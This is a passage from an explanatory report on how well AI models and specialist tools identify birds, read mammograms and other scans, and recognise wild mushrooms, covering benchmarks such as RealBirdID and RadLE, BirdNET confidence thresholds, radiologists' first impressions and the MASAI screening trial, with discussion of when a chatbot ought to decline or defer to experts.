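A developer could make a model decline whenever the probability it assigns to its best answer falls below some cut-off. This works only if that probability tends to be lower for unanswerable photos. Lawrence and colleagues calculated how often it was lower for a random unanswerable photo than for a random answerable one. Chance would give 50 per cent. The 16 models in their main comparison scored between 39.2 and 53.2 per cent, with GPT-5 at 44.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46.2. Those two tended to assign slightly higher probabilities to their answers for the photos that experts could not settle, perhaps because so many showed familiar kinds of bird.

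Models that were better at naming birds were no better at declining when they should. Between the smallest and largest versions tested of MetaCLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, species accuracy rose from 6.8 to 11.8 per cent, but the score for separating the two kinds of photo fell from 47.2 to 42.5. Lawrence and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between the two abilities among the ten picture-matching models, and call it not significant, but the scores they list give a correlation of about −0.2. Either way, a developer can't assume that a more accurate model will also be better at declining when it should. Range maps did not solve the problem either, and made the vision-language models worse at separating the photos.

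The other way to make a model decline is to ask it to. Lawrence and colleagues tried this with small open models, writing each instruction in 15 equivalent ways and counting how often the models declined to name a species in the unanswerable photos. With a plain question, InternVL3's rate typically ranged from 3 to 23 per cent depending on the wording (one standard deviation either side of its average). Gemma 3 hardly ever declined, whatever the wording.

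Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average refusal rate from 15 to 67 per cent. As with training against mirages, a developer also has to check how often the model declines to answer when the photo is good, using several wordings of the question because users' phrasing will vary.

When the models did decline, they often gave the wrong reason. Image quality was the reason Qwen2.5-VL gave for 42.4 per cent of the blocked or badly angled views on which it declined. Almost none of the models ever mentioned that the bird's voice was needed. The most cautious model declined at nearly the same rate whatever was missing, on about 28 per cent of photos that needed sound, 28 per cent of poor images and 29 per cent of blocked views.

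Giving the wrong reason leads the user to look for evidence that won't help. Someone who hears that the picture is too blurry will take a sharper one, which is no use if the two candidate species look identical. The failure is also surprising in models trained on so much text. Judging whether a wing is hidden requires vision, but field guides state which species birders tell apart by song. A model that has recognised the genus only needs to recall this and apply it, which the small models apparently did not do.

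### Newer models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current, and the open models in RealBirdID are even older, but newer tests show the same drop in accuracy from broad groups to species. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on animals, plants and other organisms. On average, they identified the phylum correctly 72 per cent of the time, but the full scientific name only 12 per cent of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones mostly at the broad levels.

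The best of the 18 vision-language models identified 26.9 per cent of species, against 54.4 per cent for BioCLIP-2. The comparison favours BioCLIP-2, the specialist model, because the pictures came from its training collection, TreeOfLife-200M. The vision-language models also had to answer without written reasoning.

*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a device in the field. They correctly identified 37 to 44 per cent of wildlife species and 77 to 80 per cent of orders, the much broader groups to which owls or ducks belong. When the models could answer freely, 5.9 to 9.6 per cent of their responses gave names that do not exist, such as a real genus with an invented species. A developer can easily catch these by checking every name against a list of known species, but this would miss most wrong answers, which named real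 species.

Reference photos can help a model identify birds. In *FieldGuideRAG* (2026), a program shortlists species, then shows the open model Qwen3-VL-32B the unknown bird next to a labelled photo of each candidate and asks whether they match. On one set of birds, the method was right 78 per cent of the time when the true species was on the shortlist. When the shortlist omits that species, every candidate is wrong, so the model needs to be able to answer "none of these".

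Developers also need to repeat their tests. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran a set of everyday tasks, some with images, on leading models every day for two weeks in August 2026. Scores changed enough from day to day that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 often traded places at the top. Today's leading models probably name birds much better than GPT-5 did, but the newer species tests measure naming, and RealBirdID gives no reason to expect that better naming brings better judgement about when to decline.

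### Merlin against people

If a user can supply a recording, a chatbot can refer them to a specialist classifier. Merlin Sound ID, part of a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, lists the birds it detects through the microphone. Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* describes 144 point counts in which a person and the app surveyed the same place together.

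| | People | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Individual detections | 382 | 222 |
| Precision (share of identifications that were correct) | 92% | 86% |
| Species that only this side correctly found | 8 | 4 |

When Merlin named a bird, it was nearly as reliable as the people, but it missed many more birds than they did. According to LPO's *Intelligence artificielle a lecoute des oiseaux* (2025), the people found three of their eight extra species, including a barred owl, by sight. The comparison is therefore a little unfair as a test of Merlin's listening, though still fair for judging whether Merlin can replace a surveyor.

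Over the whole study, Merlin reported 12 species that were not there. When the team ran it on two devices at once, the lists differed in 57 per cent of counts, perhaps because the microphones or their positions differed. Goodman suggests using Merlin as a second observer, with a person settling the disagreements. A user who gets an unexpected name could record the bird again, preferably on another phone, before accepting it.

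Some users report Merlin's identifications without checking them. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* describes how Merlin's errors reached eBird, a database of volunteers' sightings that sends out alerts about rare birds. One report put a little ringed plover, a European species, in Arkansas. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID* now warns birders not to add everything Merlin suggests to their lists. A chatbot that presents Merlin's answer as settled would make the problem worse, because the user would no longer see that the identification came from an app.

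### BirdNET and its confidence threshold

BirdNET, also from Cornell, analyses recordings in three-second pieces and gives each species it detects a confidence score of up to 1. It hides detections that score below a threshold the user chooses. To test BirdNET worldwide, Funosas and colleagues compared its output with local experts' labels for 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites. The table gives results for individual calls and songs at a threshold of 0.1. Recall is the share of the experts' identifications that BirdNET also made.

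| Region | Precision | Recall | Recorded species that BirdNET does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 56.8% | 23.6% | 16% |
| Asia | 68.0% | 25.7% | 5% |
| Central and South America | 70.7% | 45.8% | 1% |
| Europe | 60.5% | 51.2% | 1% |
| North America | 64.7% | 51.7% | 1% |
| Oceania | 69.2% | 44.8% | 28% |

BirdNET's detections were about equally reliable everywhere, but it missed far more birds in Africa and Asia. Funosas and colleagues suspect the main reason is a shortage of training recordings from those continents. Some regions had only a few sites, and the figures for Oceania come largely from Hawaii, where BirdNET's developers had unusually good material. BirdNET's failure to detect a bird is therefore weak evidence that the bird is absent, particularly in Africa, where it missed three quarters of the calls.

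BirdNET's results depend heavily on the confidence threshold. Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues recorded 930 minutes of sound from a roof in Munich for *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (2025). Two of them identified 23 species in the recordings, and the team compared that list with BirdNET's.

| Threshold | Species reported | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
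|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 93 | 23 | 70 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.8 (with another setting also adjusted) | 20 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 90% | 78% |

At the default threshold, BirdNET found every species on the experts' list and added 70 that were not on it. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removed nearly all of those but also lost five species that were present. Lowering it to 0.54 would have recovered three of the five but added nine false species. One of the two supposed errors at 0.8 was a song thrush that the experts had missed, and all 14 of BirdNET's detections of it were correct. Fairbairn and colleagues chose and scored the best settings on the same recordings, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on another roof.

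The best threshold depends on the purpose. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* recommends 0.1 to 0.3 for finding individual calls and about 0.5 for listing the species at a site. A list needs a higher threshold because a single false detection can add a species to it.

A single threshold also doesn't suit every bird. Funosas and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 0.75 removed nearly all the false detections of the chestnut-capped brushfinch and kept most of the true ones. The same change removed at least 90 per cent of the true detections of the great reed warbler. In *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights*, researchers listened to samples of BirdNET's detections and set a separate threshold for each species. This gave a precision of more than 90 per cent for 109 of 136 species.

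A score of 0.8 thus doesn't mean that BirdNET has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A chatbot should not present the score as a probability unless someone has checked such scores against correct identifications. The Finnish app in *A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data* converts its scores to probabilities before users see them, and highlights in green only those above 0.90.

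### A silent photo of a flycatcher

Suppose a user in North America sends a sharp photo of a small greenish-brown bird and asks what it is. The chatbot correctly narrows it down to two *Empidonax* species, the willow flycatcher and the alder flycatcher. Birders normally tell these two apart by song, so the photo isn't enough to identify the species, and neither a better model nor a second photo is likely to help.

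The chatbot should say that the bird is a willow or alder flycatcher, explain that the two differ in song, and ask whether it was singing. This is more useful to a birder than naming only the genus, which has over a dozen species. If the user has a recording, the chatbot can suggest Merlin or BirdNET, and an experienced local birder if the record matters. If the user only remembers the song, the chatbot can ask what it sounded like before offering the two written versions found in field guides, to avoid influencing the user's memory.

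The chatbot should also ask where and when the user took the photo. If only one of the two species occurs there at that season, the chatbot can name it as the likely one, provided it says that it is relying on the location and not on anything visible in the picture. If both occur there and the bird has flown away without singing, the chatbot should say that it could be either. Birders already accept identifications that stop short of a species. On iNaturalist, the community can agree that an identification can go no further, and the observation can still qualify as "Research Grade", the site's mark for a reliable record.

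A general instruction to refuse if unsure is a poor way to get this behaviour, because its effect varied so much in RealBirdID. A developer could instead give the model a list of species that birders separate by voice and have it check the list before naming a species. Nobody seems to have tested this on RealBirdID, but it relies on recognising the genus, which the model is better at, and on facts people have already written down.

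The usual scoring wouldn't show whether it worked. A model that always picks one of the two flycatchers will be right about half the time if both are equally common in the test, while a model that correctly says it can't tell them apart will score zero. For photos like this one, the developer should count a single species name as an error even when it is right.

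## Reading X-rays and scans

Mistakes matter far more with medical images than with birds, because a missed tumour can kill. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the patient had the disease, so radiologists can check their work and researchers can measure how good they are. Some researchers have tried to separate what radiologists see from what they can explain.

### Half a second with a mammogram

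Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad as soon as it appears, before they have found anything wrong with it. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested this with mammograms (breast X-rays). Experienced radiologists saw each image for half a second, then a blank outline of the breast. They rated how sure they were that the woman needed further tests and marked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was.

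The ratings separated abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance, but the marks were no more accurate than guesses. Evans and colleagues scored the ratings with d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images the radiologist calls abnormal. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the radiologists scored about 1.1. Someone with a d′ of 1 might flag 69 per cent of abnormal images and 31 per cent of normal ones.

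A chance glimpse of the tumour can't explain this, because the radiologists still scored a d′ of about 0.6 when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, and 0.33 to 0.40 on small patches of tissue that contained no tumour. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. If eight such patches gave independent clues, their combined d′ would be √8 times as large, or roughly 0.9 to 1.1, which is close to the radiologists' score on whole images. The cue therefore seems to be spread through the tissue.

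Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) write in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* that the features behind the radiologists' impression are still unknown. The radiologists did as well when they saw only one breast, so they did not need to compare the two. Their ratings did not follow the density of the tissue either. Blurring the images to remove fine detail cut the score from 1.06 to 0.26, so the cue is probably something in the fine texture. The radiologists' skill is a better example of tacit knowledge than chick sexing, because Heimer Carlson could at least circle the part of the picture that mattered.

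The impression can form, though only weakly, even before a tumour is visible. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) included mammograms that showed no sign of cancer, from women who later developed it. Shown one of these and a mammogram from a woman who stayed healthy, a typical reader would have rated the first as more suspicious about 55 per cent of the time. That is barely better than chance, but 20 of the 23 readers did better than chance.

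Radiologists may be able to locate some abnormalities in a quarter of a second. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an experiment in which that was long enough for them to detect a mass and say where it was. A distinct mass may be easier to locate than a subtle change in the tissue.

### What a first impression is worth

A d′ of 1 is remarkable for half a second's viewing but far too low for diagnosis. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. Among 1,000 women, a reader who flagged 69 per cent of abnormal images and 31 per cent of normal ones would catch about two of the three cancers and call back about 309 healthy women.

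Radiologists do much better when they have time to search. Raat, Farr and colleagues cite experiments in which d′ rose from about 1 after a glimpse to 1.9 with ordinary viewing for mammograms, and from 1.0 to 2.5 for chest X-rays. The early impression may still help by directing the search. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists in one experiment looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within a second of seeing the mammogram.

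First impressions also differ widely between readers. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. The intraclass correlation between readers was 0.31, on a scale where 1 means everyone gives each image the same rating and 0 means readers agree no better than chance. Only 13 of the 39 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or above, the researchers' minimum for a reliable measure.

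The test used hard cancers, each missed by one of two radiologists at the original screening, so readers might agree more about obvious tumours. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists should keep searching even when an image feels normal. They also mention earlier work in which the readers with the best first impressions were not necessarily the best at ordinary reading. So the part of the skill that radiologists find hardest to explain is real, but it is only part of what makes a good radiologist.

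### The written part of the work

Radiologists have written down much of the rest. For breast images, they use the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS reporting system, which defines four categories of breast density and a scale of suspicion on which the higher categories lead to a biopsy. Other guidance deals with particular mistakes. *Why we still miss breast cancers* warns that readers often dismiss an abnormality that appears in only one of the two standard views, although studies have found that 9 to 38 per cent of breast cancers can appear this way. It advises taking further images. A text-only model can learn all of this and could remind a doctor of it.

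Reading a scan takes more than knowing the rules. Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, gave three radiologists and four general models the same short summary of BI-RADS, then asked them to read mammograms from 179 women. The models (ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1 Pro, Sonnet-4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark) read each image twice, once as it was and once with a hand-drawn outline of any abnormality. The table gives the range of accuracy in each group.

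| Task | Radiologists | Models, plain image | Models, abnormality outlined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of five BI-RADS categories | 57–67% | 35–41% | 31–45% |
| Decide whether to do a biopsy | 85–90% | 64–71% | 61–75% |
| Tell benign from malignant | 64–83% | 65–72% | 73–79% |

The radiologists' scores in the first two rows are somewhat inflated, because two other radiologists supplied the answers counted as correct. A radiologist who shares their habits will agree with them more often, whether or not the woman has cancer. In the last row, biopsies or long-term follow-up determined the correct answers, and the gap between radiologists and models looks small.

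The difference looks smaller than it is because accuracy depends on where each reader draws the line between benign and malignant. Ardakani and colleagues also report how often a reader gives a random malignant case a higher probability of cancer than a random benign one, which doesn't depend on that line. The radiologists did so 81 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 73 per cent for the models with plain images and 76 to 87 per cent for the models with the outlines.

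Showing the models where to look, by outlining the abnormality, brought the best ones close to the radiologists, much as the instruction sheet brought novice chick sexers close to the experts. But the outlines may have given away more than the location, because a person had traced the abnormality's edge by hand, and a ragged edge can be a sign of cancer. The outlines also didn't significantly improve the models' biopsy decisions, so finding the abnormality wasn't their only problem.

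The radiologists disagreed with one another too, even with the rules in front of them and unlimited time. When they sorted breasts into the four density categories, one matched the reference answer 37 per cent of the time, another 59 per cent and the third 68 per cent. The models scored between 51 and 57 per cent. A chatbot that refers a user to a radiologist for a density rating might therefore send them to someone more or less accurate than itself. The case for referral is much stronger for biopsy decisions, where all three radiologists clearly beat every model and did not differ significantly from one another.

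### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known test of general models on difficult scans is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Version 1, released in September 2025, used 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single correct diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone. Readers had to name the most specific diagnosis they could, and got half a mark for a partly correct answer.

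| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists (average of four) | 83% |
| Radiology trainees (average of four) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The cases were deliberately hard, so a model would do better on a hospital's ordinary work. The test was also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5's score was wide, from 20 to 42 per cent. Models were instructed to give only a diagnosis, with no statement of uncertainty, so version 1 tested diagnosis but not whether a model would defer.

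When Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 through its API, raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only from 25 to 26 per cent, while the average response time rose from about 10 to 66 seconds. Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helps little on visual questions.

GPT-5's written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In one case, the tube from the left kidney bulged where it entered the bladder. The model missed the bulge, reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. In another, it described the signs of over-inflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. Better vision would have helped in the first case, but in the second the model had noticed the evidence and failed to use it.

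In November 2025, the lab ran the same cases on a new Google model and published the results as *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 per cent through its web interface and averaged 57 per cent over three runs through the developer interface. It correctly diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded bowel. A rule that chatbots should defer because they read scans worse than trainees would have been out of date after about two months.

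### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Version 2.0, from 2026, tests whether a model leaves a case to a radiologist when it should. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that 16 models and a panel of radiologists each worked through 200 cases. They rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

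The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. If a reader has a probability p of being right and answers with full confidence, the expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

A fully confident answer gains points on average only when the reader has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. At 30 per cent, it loses 4 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better choice. Under version 1's scoring, the same guess could raise the score but not lower it.

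The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. But the best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the radiologists' lead probably came from knowing which of their answers to trust.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, Claude Fable 5 had the most points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on an index of readiness to hand over cases. That index combines how reliable a model is when it answers, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it hands over the ones it is unsure about. Three imaginary models, each fully confident in every answer it gives, show how these measures can rank models differently.

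| Imaginary model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 400 |
| B | 105 | 25 | 70 | 52.5% | 800 |
| C | 85 | 5 | 110 | 42.5% | 800 |

Model A is the most accurate because it answers every case and some of its guesses are right, but it loses most of its points through wrong answers. B and C have the same number of points. When they answer, C is right 94 per cent of the time and B 81 per cent, but C passes more than half the cases to a radiologist. Whether B or C is better at deferring depends on how much the hospital values the radiologist's time compared with avoiding 20 more wrong answers.

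A hospital where a radiologist checks every diagnosis might reasonably choose the most accurate model, since the radiologist will catch many of its mistakes. For a patient alone with a chatbot, accuracy is the least useful of the three figures. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often, especially open-weight models and models trained for medicine. These tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The lab plans to keep adding new models, so the leaders will change.

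### Finding the right slice

Each RadLE version 1 case was a single image, but a CT or MRI scan is a stack of many slices, and the abnormality may be visible in only a few of them. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues gave ten models patients' histories, then added either images that a radiologist had selected or, for cases from a Chinese hospital, the whole scan as a video, with no slices picked out first.

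Adding the selected images to the history raised every model's score, by 20 to 139 per cent. All eight models that could process the full-length video scored 5 to 31 per cent lower with it than with the selected images, even though the video showed more of the scan. The video format may explain some of the loss, and the models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current. But the result is consistent with the gap between written findings and raw images described earlier, because a radiologist who selects the images has already done part of the diagnosis.

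Headlines about a model matching doctors on scans can mislead patients. A patient who uploads one picture from a disc of several hundred has probably chosen it without knowing which slice matters. The chatbot may read that slice correctly and still miss disease that is visible only on another.

Average test scores also don't show how much a model's answers change from one attempt to the next. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared models with specialists on 106 multiple-choice questions about images, mostly of the brain and spine. The specialists got 91.5 per cent right, while GPT-5 scored about 24 points lower and Gemini 2.5 about 22 points lower. When researchers repeated the test, a model could keep a similar average while changing its answers to individual questions. A steady average therefore doesn't show that a model will give a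 consistent answer about one patient's scan. As with the wine judges, asking the same question several times is an easy way to detect this inconsistency.

### Learning to see without being told

A learner may not need an explanation to pick up a perceptual skill. This complicates the simple policy that the evidence so far might suggest, which is that models should defer to experts because experts have a skill that they can't fully explain and that general models lack. In Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, 15 people with no medical training practised on mammograms over nine sessions. The only feedback they got was which category each image belonged to. Afterwards, 12 of them had improved on every kind of abnormal mammogram, including those with no visible tumour. Nobody could have told them what to look for,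 since the cue is unknown.

*Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* describes a program that calculates properties of the whole mammogram and uses them to predict how radiologists will rate it at a glance. An impression that radiologists can't put into words can therefore be partly measured from the image. The program may not have found the cue radiologists use, though, because it could be measuring a different property that rises and falls with it.

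A specialist classifier learns much as Raat's volunteers did, but from far more examples. Training adjusts the network whenever its output is wrong, so someone has to supply the right answers but doesn't have to explain them. In the swap test by Lotfinia and colleagues, an image-only classifier of this kind relied on the X-ray more than any of the vision-language models did.

The largest practical test of a specialist system is a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The system's developers had trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 mammography scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram,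 or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the system marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round.

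| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if its rate was no more than 20 per cent higher, and the top of the interval is below that limit. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The "12 per cent fewer" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* could be due to chance.

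The difference in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance. Going by the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 29 per cent more, while radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping the women. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain all of the improvement.

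MASAI is the best argument against a general rule that models should defer to people on perceptual tasks. In the standard group, two trained radiologists read every image, as such a rule would recommend, and they found a smaller share of the cancers than radiologists using the AI system did. A chatbot that told a hospital to rely on human readers instead of this system would be giving poor advice. But the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one read every mammogram in both groups. It also can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

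### Which machine, and trained on what

Some models fall between a specialist classifier and a general chatbot. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes radiology reports and answers questions about X-rays. Its developer, Harrison.ai, trained it on about 6.5 million studies, first adapting a language model to radiology reports, then teaching an image encoder to match each image with the right description. The wrong descriptions became harder to reject as training went on, until they read almost like the right one but differed in a medically important detail. The encoder could then no longer succeed by matching general wording and had to use the relevant part of the image.

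Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only system in its developer's comparison to pass a simulated version of an exam for British radiologists. Mall and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of its predecessor, in which assessors judged 65.4 per cent of the earlier model's draft reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6 per cent of radiologists' reports. Harrison.Rad 1.5 learned from millions of images paired with written reports, which is very different from reading a textbook about X-rays. The reports recorded what radiologists saw in each case, but did not have to explain how they saw it.

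A model labelled "medical" has not necessarily had this kind of training. The medical models in RadLE 2.0 were among the overconfident ones, and LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question in the swap test. Good training on one kind of image also doesn't automatically carry over to another. Harrison.Rad 1.5 covers ordinary X-rays and mammograms, so its exam result doesn't show how well it would read CT scans. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 was strong on medical questions in text but had trouble with questions about mammograms, which purpose-built systems answered much better.

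Radiologists can't fully explain their skill in words. This is a reason to doubt a model that has mainly read about radiology, but not one that has learned from enough images with reliable diagnoses. Before trusting a model with a scan, a developer should find out what kinds of images it trained on, whether the diagnoses came from biopsies or only from radiologists' opinions, and how well it performs on images like those users will send.

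Even a very good system can fail on the last point. Suppose a woman photographs her mammogram on a clinic's screen and asks a chatbot whether she needs a biopsy. The photo has probably lost some of the fine detail that carried the signal in the half-second experiments, and it may show only one of the two standard views. A system like the one in MASAI works from the clinic's original files, which she doesn't have. The chatbot should refer the decision to the breast clinic, where a radiologist can use such a system if one is available. If she has the written report, the chatbot can explain what its BI-RADS category means, because that part of radiology is already in words.

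## Identifying wild mushrooms and plants for eating

A forager can pick a mushroom, ask a chatbot about it and eat it the same evening without anybody checking the answer, whereas a patient who asks about a mammogram will normally see a doctor before anyone acts on it. A mushroom photo also leaves out more of what an expert would use for identification than a bird photo does.

### What a mycologist gets from the whole mushroom

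Claypool (2024), research director of the American consumer group Public Citizen, writes in *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* that a picture of the top of the cap is almost never enough to identify a mushroom. An identifier also checks the underside and edge of the cap, the stem, its base, and whether the mushroom grows on soil or wood, and which kind of wood. Some mushrooms change colour when cut, and the speed of the change is also a clue. Smell can be a key feature, and experienced identifiers sometimes taste a small piece and spit it out. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, an Australian newspaper article, also lists texture and the time of year.

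A user can supply some of this with more photos. A guide to Californian fungi quoted by Quesma, a software company that has tested chatbots on mushrooms, calls for at least three: the mushroom where it grows, the cap, and the stem and gills. To photograph other features, the forager first has to cut the flesh and watch it, or leave the cap on paper for hours to get a spore print.

A forager can convey smell and texture to a chatbot only in words. That may be enough for the aniseed funnel, which smells of aniseed, but many smells are harder to describe.

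Some mushrooms lose identifying features as they age. Webcaps, a group that includes deadly species, have a cobweb-like veil over their gills when young, and guidebooks tell people who pick blewits, an edible mushroom, to check for it. Claypool notes that the veil disappears as the mushroom matures, so a beginner who sees no veil on an old specimen has learned very little. An expert would also have to rely on something else.

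Claypool also writes that AI identification tools can consider only a mushroom's immediate appearance. That is true of an app that accepts only photos, but a chatbot user can also type that the mushroom grew on a dead beech and smelled of flour. The model may not make good use of such information. When Quesma told chatbots that the photos came from Denmark, their identifications did not improve.

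### Phone apps on mushrooms

Poison specialists in the Australian state of Victoria noticed more poisonings in which an app had called a poisonous species edible, so they tested three mushroom identification apps. For *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), three researchers separately ran each app on photos of 78 specimens. The state's poisons centre and botanic gardens had received the photos in 2020 and 2021, and a mycologist confirmed each specimen's identity.

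| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The ranking is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49 per cent score runs from 0 to 100, probably because the score is based on just three testers' results. Still, the app with the lowest score on poisonous species did best on death caps, so a forager can't judge from an overall score how well an app handles the one species most likely to kill.

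The photos were realistic because many came from people worried about something that they, a child or a pet had eaten. Claypool adds that the apps sometimes mistook poisonous Australian species for similar edible ones from North America. Human foragers make the same mistake when they move abroad and find a mushroom that looks like one from home.

These apps are several years old, but newer tests have not shown their successors to be reliable. According to the Australian newspaper article, a study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply when the light was poor, when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, or when the mushroom was still a young button or had been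 cleaned for cooking.

One wrong answer in seven would be a good result if the tool only had to name species. But the figure counts every mistake equally, whether a tool confused two edible species or called a deadly one edible. It also counts answers like "apple", which are harmless because nobody would believe them.

### Current chatbots on 1,040 photos

Quesma's September 2026 test separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. It is a project by one engineer at the company, not a journal study, but the code, photo list and all the answers are public, so anyone can rerun it.

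The photos come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, to which volunteers send their finds. Experts verify the names, in some cases with DNA sequencing. The engineer chose 55 species, mostly ones that can legally be sold in Poland or that Wikipedia lists as deadly, and used about 20 photos of each. Each model was given one photo at a time and had to reply with only the Latin names of the five most likely species.

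| Model | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 30% |

The two Gemini models named an edible species for about 12 per cent of the poisonous mushrooms. That is only some 40 or 45 photos, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model that people can run on their own computers, named an edible species for over a third.

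Some species were much more dangerous than others. The next table pools answers from all the models, including the weak ones, so the best models would do better than these results.

| Poisonous species | Correct | Mistaken for an edible species | Typical edible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |
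| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |

Foragers make some of these mistakes too. The funeral bell contains the same type of poison as the death cap and looks much like the sheathed woodtuft, which people gather for soup. heise online's *Pilze sammeln mit KI* (2026) used this pair to warn German readers that apps and chatbots sometimes give deadly advice.

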